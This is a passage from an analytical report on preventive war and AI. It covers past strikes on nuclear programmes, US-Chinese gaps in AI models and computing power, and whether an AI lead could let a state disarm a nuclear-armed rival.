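| 2007 | United States | A reactor in Syria | President George W. Bush refused Israel's request, and Israel bombed it instead |

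Democracy may partly explain American restraint. Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) argued that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Levy thinks this is too strong, although he finds it plausible that democratic leaders face tighter constraints. Schweller's claim looks even weaker since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026 with the stated aim of keeping it from building a bomb. The claim may still hold for wars against opponents of similar strength, which would include any war between the United States and China.

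### Osirak and Iran

By Fuhrmann's count, states targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times between 1941 and the early 2010s. Most of these attacks came during wars that had begun for other reasons. The best-known exception is Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, a reactor France had supplied to Iraq. Iranian jets had slightly damaged it the year before. The Israeli raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, but it did not lead to a wider war.

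Scholars still dispute how much time the raid gained. Fuhrmann sees evidence that past strikes delayed the programmes they hit, while Dan Reiter, another political scientist, is more doubtful. Iraq did not give up, and by the Gulf War of 1991 it had a programme to enrich uranium, which offers a route to a bomb without a reactor. The United States did not bomb some of Iraq's nuclear plants in that war because it did not know where they were or that they existed.

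Iraq's nuclear program in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 each depended on one main facility. More than a decade before the strikes on Iran, Fuhrmann warned that Iran would be a harder target because an attacker would probably have to destroy at least six sites.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants Iran was known to be running, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The White House said the attack had "totally obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. American and Israeli intelligence reports estimated that it had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by between one or two years and "several", according to The Algemeiner's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Believes Iran's Enriched Uranium Survived War With Israel* (2025). Iranian officials said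 the damage had stopped enrichment altogether.

The enriched uranium was easier to protect than the plants. Scientific American reported an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimate that Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the strikes, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Uranium at that level has already been through most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90 per cent. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that this stockpile likely survived.

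The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026. After three months of war, the IAEA had made no major change to its assessment of Iran's nuclear programme, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). Two months later, Iran was still thought to hold enough uranium for up to ten bombs, according to Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Nobody outside Iran can check, because Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites since June 2025. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the first strikes, and the IAEA had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear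 material.

The strikes therefore set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium but left its rivals knowing less about what remained. The strikes may not have interrupted any work on a weapon, since Iran had decided not to renew its weapons programme, according to American intelligence cited by Piotrowski (2026) in *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium*. Piotrowski thinks the war forces Iran to choose between limiting its nuclear ambitions and restarting that programme.

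Debs and Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* finds that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that are not arming, because an easy and reliable attack is worth making on weaker evidence. An attack on a state that was not building a bomb would fit this result, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq does. American leaders justified the invasion mainly by the fear of an Iraqi bomb, but Iraq turned out to have no active programme to build one.

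### Two statistical studies

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Past violent conflict between the two states made both attacks and serious consideration of them more likely. The estimated coefficient was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. A later team reran the original data and code and obtained the same figures. The 95 per cent range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. If the coefficient is on the logit scale, which researchers often use for yes-or-no outcomes, past conflict multiplied the odds by anything from a little more than two to more than a hundred.

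States were also more likely to target a programme if they thought its owner might use the bomb or behave aggressively in other ways. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither fear of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter them. This is odd because American officials held back from bombing China and North Korea partly for fear of the consequences, and Indian officials worried that other countries would condemn a raid on Kahuta. The way the study counts cases may explain the difference. If a government plans a strike and then drops it for fear of the consequences, the study still counts it as a case of serious consideration. Fear of retaliation may therefore stop leaders from carrying out a strike even if it does little to stop them from planning one.

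Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, study wars between pairs of states in general. The theory of preventive war concerns the power leaders expect a rival to have, but data usually measure the power it already has. Bell and Johnson therefore built a statistical model to forecast future power. They found that states were more likely to start a war against another state when its forecast chances of winning a future war were better.

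That result supports the theory more directly than a count of wars can, but it concerns relative risk, and the absolute risk can still be low. If two states have a 1 in 2,000 chance of going to war in a given year, an expected shift in power that tripled this chance would raise it to 3 in 2,000. A statistical forecast also differs from what leaders believed at the time. Japan's planners might have agreed with a statistician about American shipbuilding, but a statistical model would not have included the "missile gap", which existed only in American estimates.

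Sudden advances in technology are even harder to measure. Levy points out that the standard indicators, such as the size of armies, economies and populations, track slow changes in power fairly well but miss abrupt ones. They would not have shown the significance of the Trans-Siberian Railway, whose completion Japan feared when it attacked Russia in 1904, or of the Iraqi nuclear programme. They would probably also miss an AI breakthrough, which is the kind of shift that worries people most.

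### The windows that nobody used

Van Evera's nine wars don't show how often windows lead to war, because nobody has a reliable count of the windows. Nine wars would be half of the total if there had been 18 windows of similar size since 1756, but only one in twenty if there had been 180. Windows that passed without war are hard to count because a government that considers attacking and decides against it may leave a single memo, while wars leave archives and memoirs.

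Van Evera recognized that a proper test would compare how often war broke out in times and places with large windows and with small ones, but he judged that collecting the data would take an enormous effort. He instead studied Japan, Germany and the United States during periods when windows changed in size, and found that leaders often hurried, distrusted agreements and talked of fighting before it was too late. This is good evidence that windows change how governments think, but weaker evidence about how often windows cause wars, because he chose the German and Japanese cases partly for their large windows.

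Leaders' statements about their motives can also mislead. Leaders may present conquest as prevention because it sounds more respectable. Hitler justified several of his invasions by claiming that the victims would otherwise have attacked Germany later. Leaders may also hide a preventive motive, as when the Germans insisted in 1914 on letting Russia mobilise first so that Russia would take the blame. Private records made before a decision are more trustworthy than speeches or memoirs, which is one reason Moltke's remarks in July 1914 are better evidence than Bethmann-Hollweg's in 1918.

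The cases suggest that fear of decline has repeatedly pushed governments towards war when they already expected to fight. They are much weaker evidence that a large gap in power will usually lead to an attack.

### How far AI resembles a nuclear programme

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the obvious precedent for an attack on an AI programme. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, and civilian use has not protected nuclear plants from attack. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor because it did not trust Iraq's intentions, even though the reactor was officially civilian and under international inspection. A data centre that trains models for both hospitals and armies would raise the same suspicion, and inspectors would find it harder than at a reactor to tell whether its main purpose was civilian or military.

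Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, disagree about superintelligence. They argue that a project to build it would look very different from civilian AI and have few ties to the rest of the economy, so other states could verify that nobody was running one. So far, however, the companies that build frontier models also sell them to the public, and use much the same chips and staff for both.

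A greater difference is that AI models can be copied. Centrifuges and reactors take years to replace, while a company can copy a trained model to another country in hours. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips and delay future training, but would not necessarily destroy existing models. Iran's stockpile has posed a similar problem on a smaller scale, since 441 kilograms of uranium are far easier to hide than an enrichment plant. Copying also helps states that are behind. If they can steal or download a model soon after its release, the leader's advantage may be too brief to justify a war.

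Nuclear programmes also have clear thresholds, such as producing weapons-grade uranium or conducting a first test. Levy thinks that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke an attack when they cross such a threshold. AI has no agreed equivalent, so a rival may not know when it has reached its last chance to act, and could wait too long or attack because of a false alarm. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would resemble the bomb only if it brought a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains through their own projects.

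Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments built the first atomic bombs and could have ordered the work to stop. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two overlapping races, one among about five companies and one between the United States and China, and notes that the US government has chosen not to regulate its side. An American president who promised China to hold AI back would first need the power to make the companies comply. Chinese leaders might also struggle to tell a commercial product from a government weapons project, and a company hoping to attract investors has a strong incentive to exaggerate what its next model will do.

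The states most likely to fight over AI already have nuclear weapons. States have sometimes considered striking a nuclear-armed country's nuclear facilities, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969, but hardly any have tried. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear reactor near Dimona in 1991, while it was losing the Gulf War, and none landed close.

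## How large are the AI gaps between states, and how long do they last?

In late 2026, the best Chinese models are roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. In computing power, China is perhaps two years behind. Nobody can tell from public evidence which country's armed forces make better use of AI. Most other states build no frontier models and own few advanced chips, so they face the widest gaps.

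### How far apart the models are

Testers compare models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7 per cent apart, but a small difference in scores can take months to close. Many analysts therefore express the gap as a lag, the time since the leader's models first reached the follower's current level.

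*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Companies publish the weights of open-weight models, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. They keep the weights of closed models private and sell access instead. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The first publicly available closed model to score at least as well on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis was Claude Fable 5.1, which the American company Anthropic had released 93 days earlier.

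A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Moonshot had unveiled the model 12 days earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), when the lag was 52 days. On another Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored GPT-6 Astra, from the American company OpenAI.

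In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI compared the American and Chinese trends using a method from school testing that estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

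On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report, DeepSeek V4 Pro appears only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and some of them are not public, so developers could not easily have trained their models on those. On one private test, which involves translating programs from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, they scored 100 and 97 per cent respectively.

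CAISI is part of a government that is itself in the race, but *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern. Open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Military problems are more like the private tests, because developers have not practised on them, so the longer estimates are probably the better guide to military use. However, CAISI's estimate predates Kimi K3.1 Pro.

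Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cyber tasks.

| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best US and Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
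| US frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Closed and open-weight models | From January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Closed and open-weight models, by length of task | September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Closed and open-weight models, cyber tasks only | 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Closed models and the best Chinese open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
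| Closed models and the best US open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

Some of the spread comes from how the lag is calculated. Scores jump from one model to the next, so the leader has rarely released a model that exactly matches the follower's score. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measuring from the leader's next model above that score understates the lag, while measuring from the next one below overstates it. Raschka uses the next model above, while CAISI avoids the problem by fitting smooth trend lines.

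A single release can also change the lag by months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's V3 almost ten months behind in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 a month later, and by Raschka's count it was about four months behind.

### Computing power and military use

The American lead in computing power is larger than the lead in models, and it is growing. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 per cent of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *US Holds over 70 Per Cent of Global AI Compute* (何, 2026). China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. Epoch based its estimates mainly on customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging.

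*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If both countries' total computing power grew at that rate, China, which has about a seventh as much as the United States, would need a little over two years to reach the present American total. China's models are only months behind, so building a good model must depend on more than computing power. But even if its models were equally good, China could run only about a seventh as many copies of them as the United States could.

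Customs records can miss smuggled chips. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Counting large data centres is even less reliable. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has three of the world's 60 largest, but those 60 sites account for only about 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

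Military adoption has no comparable index. Outsiders can see contracts, exercises and the equipment armies use in war, but not how often officers consult a model or whether they act on its advice. *Red Lines*, a report by the American think tank CNAS that the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu, 2026) published in translation, judges that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that high energy use and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment. A congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has an annex on the Chinese AI developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Even evidence of a link between the two would not show how well the force uses any technology it receives.

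Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the effect of AI on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. He compared a force that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The best model may not be the easiest to absorb. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers, partly because of constraints on their industry, are competing on things other than building the most advanced models. A cheap model that runs on modest hardware could reach more military units than a stronger one that needs a data centre.

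### What shortens a lead

Once a company publishes a model's weights, any government with enough chips can run the model, and the company cannot take it back. So in early December 2026, no state with the right hardware had to be more than about three months behind in the general quality of its models. The hardware is an obstacle because open models can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 3 trillion weights. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones.

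Distillation lets a developer learn from a closed model without having its weights. The developer sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. However, the committee was arguing for tougher measures against China, and it is hard to tell how much of a model's ability came from distillation. Distillation also works best for catching up, since a developer can't copy abilities that the leader's model doesn't yet have.

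A state could close the gap faster by stealing the weights of a closed model. It would then have an equal model as soon as it had the chips to run the stolen one. It would still lack much of the knowledge needed to build the next model, and it would start to fall behind again when the leader released a successor.

Falling costs help followers too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fall about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, slowing to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks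 are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

At 13-fold a year, prices fall sevenfold in about nine months. If prices reflect the computing power a task needs, a state with a seventh of America's computing power could do as much work of a given quality nine months from now as the United States can do today. The United States could still do seven times as much by then. That lead matters when each side has to outdo the other, as in designing weapons and defences against them. It matters less for a fixed job, such as checking every satellite picture of a border each morning, because a state that can already do the whole job gains little from more computing power.

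### What could lengthen a lead

A shortage of chips could widen the gap in models as well as computing power. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Epoch's research, which Stewart summarises, also finds China more exposed than the United States to disruption in the chip supply chain. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have a narrow window in which they could pull ahead by building AI infrastructure, a prospect that could worry Chinese planners.

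AI that speeds up AI research could also widen the gap, because a lag of the same length would then cover more progress. If an American company doubled its research speed while seven months ahead of a Chinese one, the Chinese company would still need seven months to match the American company's current model. In that time, the American company would make as much progress as it used to make in 14 months.

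The lag would grow if the Chinese company gained less speed from the same model. That could happen because AI researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. But experiments that take weeks would limit both companies' gains. According to Stewart, Epoch has found that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising rapidly. At least one leading company therefore expects AI to help substantially, though its spending doesn't show how much faster its research goes.

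A company can also protect its lead by keeping its strongest models for its own use. Outsiders cannot download such a model or query it for distillation, so they would have to steal it or make the same progress themselves. If companies used these models to speed up their research, the public would see only the slower progress of released models.

### Models that rivals cannot see

Raschka's lags are based on the date the public could first use each model, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true lag is the public lag plus the time the leader held back its model, minus the time the follower held back its own. Suppose the public lag was three months. If Anthropic had used its model internally for four months before release and Moonshot had done so for one, the true lag would be six months. If Anthropic had held its model back for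 one month and Moonshot for four, the true lag would be zero.

A government may be able to find out how long its own companies hold models back, but it has to guess how long its rival's companies do. It can't learn much when a leading company stops releasing models, because the company's research may have stalled, or it may have built something it considers too dangerous or too valuable to sell.

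American analysts disproved the missile gap by photographing possible launch sites. Satellites can also photograph a data centre and its power supply, which gives a rival some idea of the computing power inside but not of what the models can do. Pruet and colleagues warn that an advance made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible to see from outside. Technical leads have stayed hidden before. The British intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, years before anyone described it in public.

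AI could also make such secrets harder to keep. A rival might use its own AI to discover the same algorithm or principle of weapons physics independently, without any spying. The leading state could then lose its advantage without knowing it, and two governments might make the same discovery while each believes it is the only one to have done so.

### Two measures of usable computing power

Pruet and colleagues propose two metrics that would bring estimates closer to what a state could use in a crisis. One, National Inference Compute, is the rate at which a country can keep producing model output of a given quality. One could count the output in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The quality has to be fixed because tokens from a model that cannot do the job are useless.

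Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between when a government decides to use computing power for a national purpose and when that power is available. A country with a huge number of chips spread among private companies might still be slow to put them to military use. A rival with fewer chips but closer ties between its data centres and its armed forces could be ready sooner.

For example, one state might produce 70 units of output a day but need 60 days to mobilise, while another might produce 10 units a day but need only five days. The second state would lead in total output until about day 69. A six-week crisis would end before the first state had produced anything, despite its sevenfold advantage in daily output.

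Epoch's estimates of national shares are a starting point for the first metric. The second, latency, would be much harder for outsiders to estimate because it depends on laws, contracts and emergency plans. A government might also have reason to hide a long latency, since rivals who knew about it would see that a sudden attack could succeed before the country's computing power came into use.

### States outside the United States and China

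If the United States has about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10, all other countries share the remaining 18 per cent. Sales of computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, so a country that buys the same amount next year as this year will see its share of new purchases fall by 60 per cent.

Few of these countries have competitive models of their own. In Epoch's data, Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored about the same as an Anthropic model from October 2024. That suggests a lag of roughly half a year, but the estimate is uncertain enough that Medium 3 could have been only as good as the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023. Mozilla describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Foreign suppliers can't withdraw that model, but no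 Swiss model has come close to the best American ones.

Pruet and colleagues think the future of these states depends on how much computing power the most important advances will need. If those advances need far more than anyone has used so far, only the United States and perhaps China will be able to make them, and other states could become militarily irrelevant unless they reach an agreement. If they need very little, even small groups might develop dangerous military capabilities.

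For most governments, access to a model matters more than the ability to build one. A government that rents the best American model can use it from the day of release, so it has no lag until the supplier cuts it off. A neighbour that relies on open-weight models would be about three months behind in general ability and six or seven months behind on cyber tasks. Two such neighbours may therefore have similar models, and the differences between their armed forces may come mostly from chips, trained staff and speed of adoption.

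### A seven-month lead and an eight-year weapon

Weapons take much longer to deploy than AI models. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines, and Pruet and colleagues' account implies that the last will not deploy until around 2040. Epoch puts the average AI lead for 2023 to 2025 at seven months, which looks short compared with the time such a programme takes.

Suppose two rivals start work on the same day on a missile that normally needs four years of design, then six years for purchase, production and delivery to units. A new AI model doubles the speed of design but doesn't shorten the later stages. The leader has the model from the first day and finishes its design in 24 months. The laggard works at the normal pace for seven months, then gets an equal model and finishes after 27.5 months. Their missiles enter service 3.5 months apart, after programmes of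 about eight years. The gap is only half of the seven-month lag because the laggard keeps working while it waits for the model.

Slow adoption would delay the laggard more than getting the model late. If its designers took another two years to start using the model, they would finish 15.5 months after the leader's designers. A government that wants to avoid falling behind in weapons may therefore gain more by training its engineers than by obtaining each new model a few months sooner.

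A short lead could matter more if the advantage comes from software that runs on equipment already in service. An army can send new targeting software to drones it already owns, or use a better planning model in its headquarters, without waiting for new equipment to be built. The leader's window of advantage in the field then lasts as long as the lag between the two states' models, plus the time the laggard takes to adopt its new model, minus the time the leader takes. If the lag is three months, and the leader needs six months to adopt a model while the laggard needs two, the window never opens, because the laggard's forces get the new ability a month before the leader's do.

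To use a window, a government has to recognise its advantage, decide on war and prepare an attack before the window closes. Japan expected its naval advantage in 1941 to last a year or two. A three-month window would leave little time unless the government had already planned the war and was waiting for a chance, or the operation was small and quick, like a cyberattack.

The most worrying case is one in which AI exposes a weakness that only new hardware can fix, because a lead of a few months could then open a window of vulnerability that lasts for years. One state might use a model to find a way to detect a rival's stealth aircraft or vessels. The rival might get an equal model seven months later and find the same weakness, but still need ten years to replace its fleet.

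## Could an AI lead disarm a nuclear-armed rival?

An AI lead could help a state find and destroy more of a rival's nuclear weapons, but probably not enough for its leaders to count on escaping retaliation. A few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. The danger would be greatest if the lead lasted for years and the rival had a small arsenal or was slow to protect it. Even the fear of a disarming strike is dangerous, because a state that worries about losing its weapons may handle them in riskier ways.

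### How nuclear weapons limit a lead

A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. The United States spreads its weapons across silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry some of their missiles on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. In the bargaining model, retaliation would make war so destructive that even a large shift in power gives neither side a reason to fight.

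Fearon, whose work underlies that model, wrote a chapter on AGI and nuclear weapons for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that nuclear weapons changed politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

Fearon compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, and may care more about the outcome. If AI made one country's economy many times larger, that country would still face the same auction unless it could take away its rival's ability to retaliate.

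### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

A counterforce strike aims to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six conditions for success. The attacker must keep its rival from launching while the strike is on its way. It must destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and shoot down any missiles that survive. Its own leaders must also be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

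An attacker could be almost certain to destroy any given weapon and still be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose the rival has 300 missiles and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying all 300 would be only about 5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.98 per cent chance against each. These calculations assume that each missile's fate is independent of the others. In practice, one unknown flaw in the attacker's plan could spare many missiles at once.

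Missile defence would let the attacker miss a few missiles in its first strike. If the attacker destroyed 95 per cent of the 300 missiles and could stop each of the remaining 15 with 95 per cent reliability, the chance that at least one got through would still be slightly more than half. If the rival had started with only 20 missiles, one would survive the strike, and the chance of it getting through would be about 5 per cent.

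An attacker might also try to cut the rival's leaders off from their weapons. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that this might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have told the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to pass on a launch order if its leaders were dead, although accounts differ on how it worked.

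### Pimpale's cost argument

Pimpale thinks the six conditions have protected nuclear states mainly because meeting them would cost too much. He measures this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of countering it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. A state that relies on missile defence must spend $10 for every $1 its rival spends on missiles, so the rival can overwhelm the defence by building more missiles.

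If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still cost $1 million, the state with interceptors would need to spend only 10 cents for each dollar its rival spent. Pimpale expects similar savings on the satellites and underwater drones that would search for mobile launchers and submarines. He also argues that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Expected deaths might then fall from millions to tens of thousands, which could weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

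In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale assumes that by the mid-2030s AI can do most routine office work and programming, and that either the United States or China is well ahead of the other. He doesn't assume superintelligence. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which in his example would cost $1 trillion before prices fall and $10 billion afterwards. The United States now has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target.

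His shorter article forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper, but the example assumes that the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. The table shows how much this difference matters and adds some complications. At today's accuracy, four interceptors have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping one missile. The row with decoys assumes that each decoy costs $10,000 and looks exactly like a missile.

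| Case | Rival spends | Cost of stopping it | Defence spending per $1 of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | $1 million | $10 million | $10 |
| Interceptors 10 times cheaper | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| Interceptors 100 times cheaper | $1 million | $100,000 | $0.10 |
| The same, with four interceptors per missile | $1 million | $400,000 | $0.40 |
| The same, with nine decoys per missile | $1.09 million | $4 million | $3.67 |
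| Both sides' weapons 100 times cheaper, one interceptor per missile | $10,000 | $100,000 | $10 |

Cheap, convincing decoys would return the advantage to the rival even if the price of interceptors fell a hundredfold. AI might learn to tell decoys from missiles, but Winter-Levy points out that it would need reliable data on them, which rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify. In the last row, the rival has the same AI and its costs have fallen by the same factor, so the ratio returns to its original value.

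Cheap weapons can already destroy some expensive nuclear forces. In Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked its strategic bombers. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, quotes an analyst's estimate that one $500 drone destroyed a bomber worth tens of millions of dollars. Russia had long warned that such an attack could provoke a nuclear response, but none came. But the raid left most of Russia's nuclear forces untouched, and parked bombers are much easier to find than submarines.

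### What the lower prices depend on

Pimpale's forecast depends on how much of a weapon's cost comes from work that AI could do. He looks at the accounts of two companies that launch satellites, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration take another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on making and launching their products.

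If AI did all the research, sales and administration for free, total costs would still be about a third to a half of what they are now. For total costs to fall tenfold, the cost of making and launching the products would also have to drop by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. For them to fall a hundredfold, it would have to drop by 97 or 98 per cent.

Pimpale replies that the price of parts also includes a lot of intellectual work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and testing, spread over few sales. Defence companies also pay for extra paperwork and for staff with security clearances. This is good reason to expect large savings on equipment made in small numbers. But if a state ordered 100,000 interceptors, the research cost per interceptor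 would already be small, so making that research free would save little on each one.

The forecast doesn't assume better robots, so people and existing machines would still have to build and run the factories. Fearon expects this to be slow because a new weapon requires thousands of small decisions by people and organisations whose interests conflict. Testing also takes time, and Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments and report the results.

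Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to build these systems once its AI lead was large enough. If the lead were seven months, the average from 2023 to 2025, the rival would have AI as good as the leader started with at least 17 months before the leader finished. It could then build missiles and decoys at the new low prices. Pimpale's argument therefore depends on leads growing much longer, which he thinks may happen as governments guard AI secrets more closely and AI speeds up its own development.

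### An operation nobody can rehearse

Pimpale treats a disarming strike mainly as too expensive to attempt, but Fearon thinks the greater obstacle is uncertainty, which more spending may not remove. Thousands of steps would all have to go right on the first attempt. AI could improve simulations of a strike, but nobody would have data from real attacks to check them against.

A state could rehearse parts of the operation by trying to track its own submarines or intercept its own missiles. But it couldn't test its plans against countermeasures that its rival had kept secret. Lin (2025) points out in *More Data Is Not the Answer* that the rival knows its own forces well and can try out many ways of protecting them.

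Many of these protections are simple. A state can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers or make its real launchers drive faster. It can cut its command systems off from outside networks, known as "air-gapping", so that hackers cannot easily reach them. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could find ways to deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon thinks it did so partly because it worried about American missile defence.

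Pimpale answers that an attacker with better AI could respond to each new protection faster than its rival could invent the next. That speed would help more against a decoy or jammer the attacker had already noticed than against a hidden missile it didn't know existed.

Edward Geist, in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), challenges the hope that enough sensors and computing power would eventually reveal everything. The American military has held this hope before. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to track and target anything moving on the earth's surface.

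According to Lin, Geist gives two reasons for doubt. The first is that some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies lie. An analyst therefore needs a theory about which reports to ignore, and more reports of the same doubtful quality cannot supply one. The second reason is from computer science. Many arrangements of enemy forces could explain the same set of reports, and the computation needed to find the right one can grow faster than computers improve, so the answer might come too late, after the launchers have moved.

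Lin admires the book but notes that the results from computer science apply to the hardest possible cases, which an attacker might never face, and that an approximate answer can take far less computing than an exact one. Winter-Levy, too, hesitates to call the problem unsolvable for very advanced AI. The point about deception is harder to rebut, since a rival can use AI to create false signals. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Geist's view that AI may become a "fog of war machine" and help nuclear deterrence survive.

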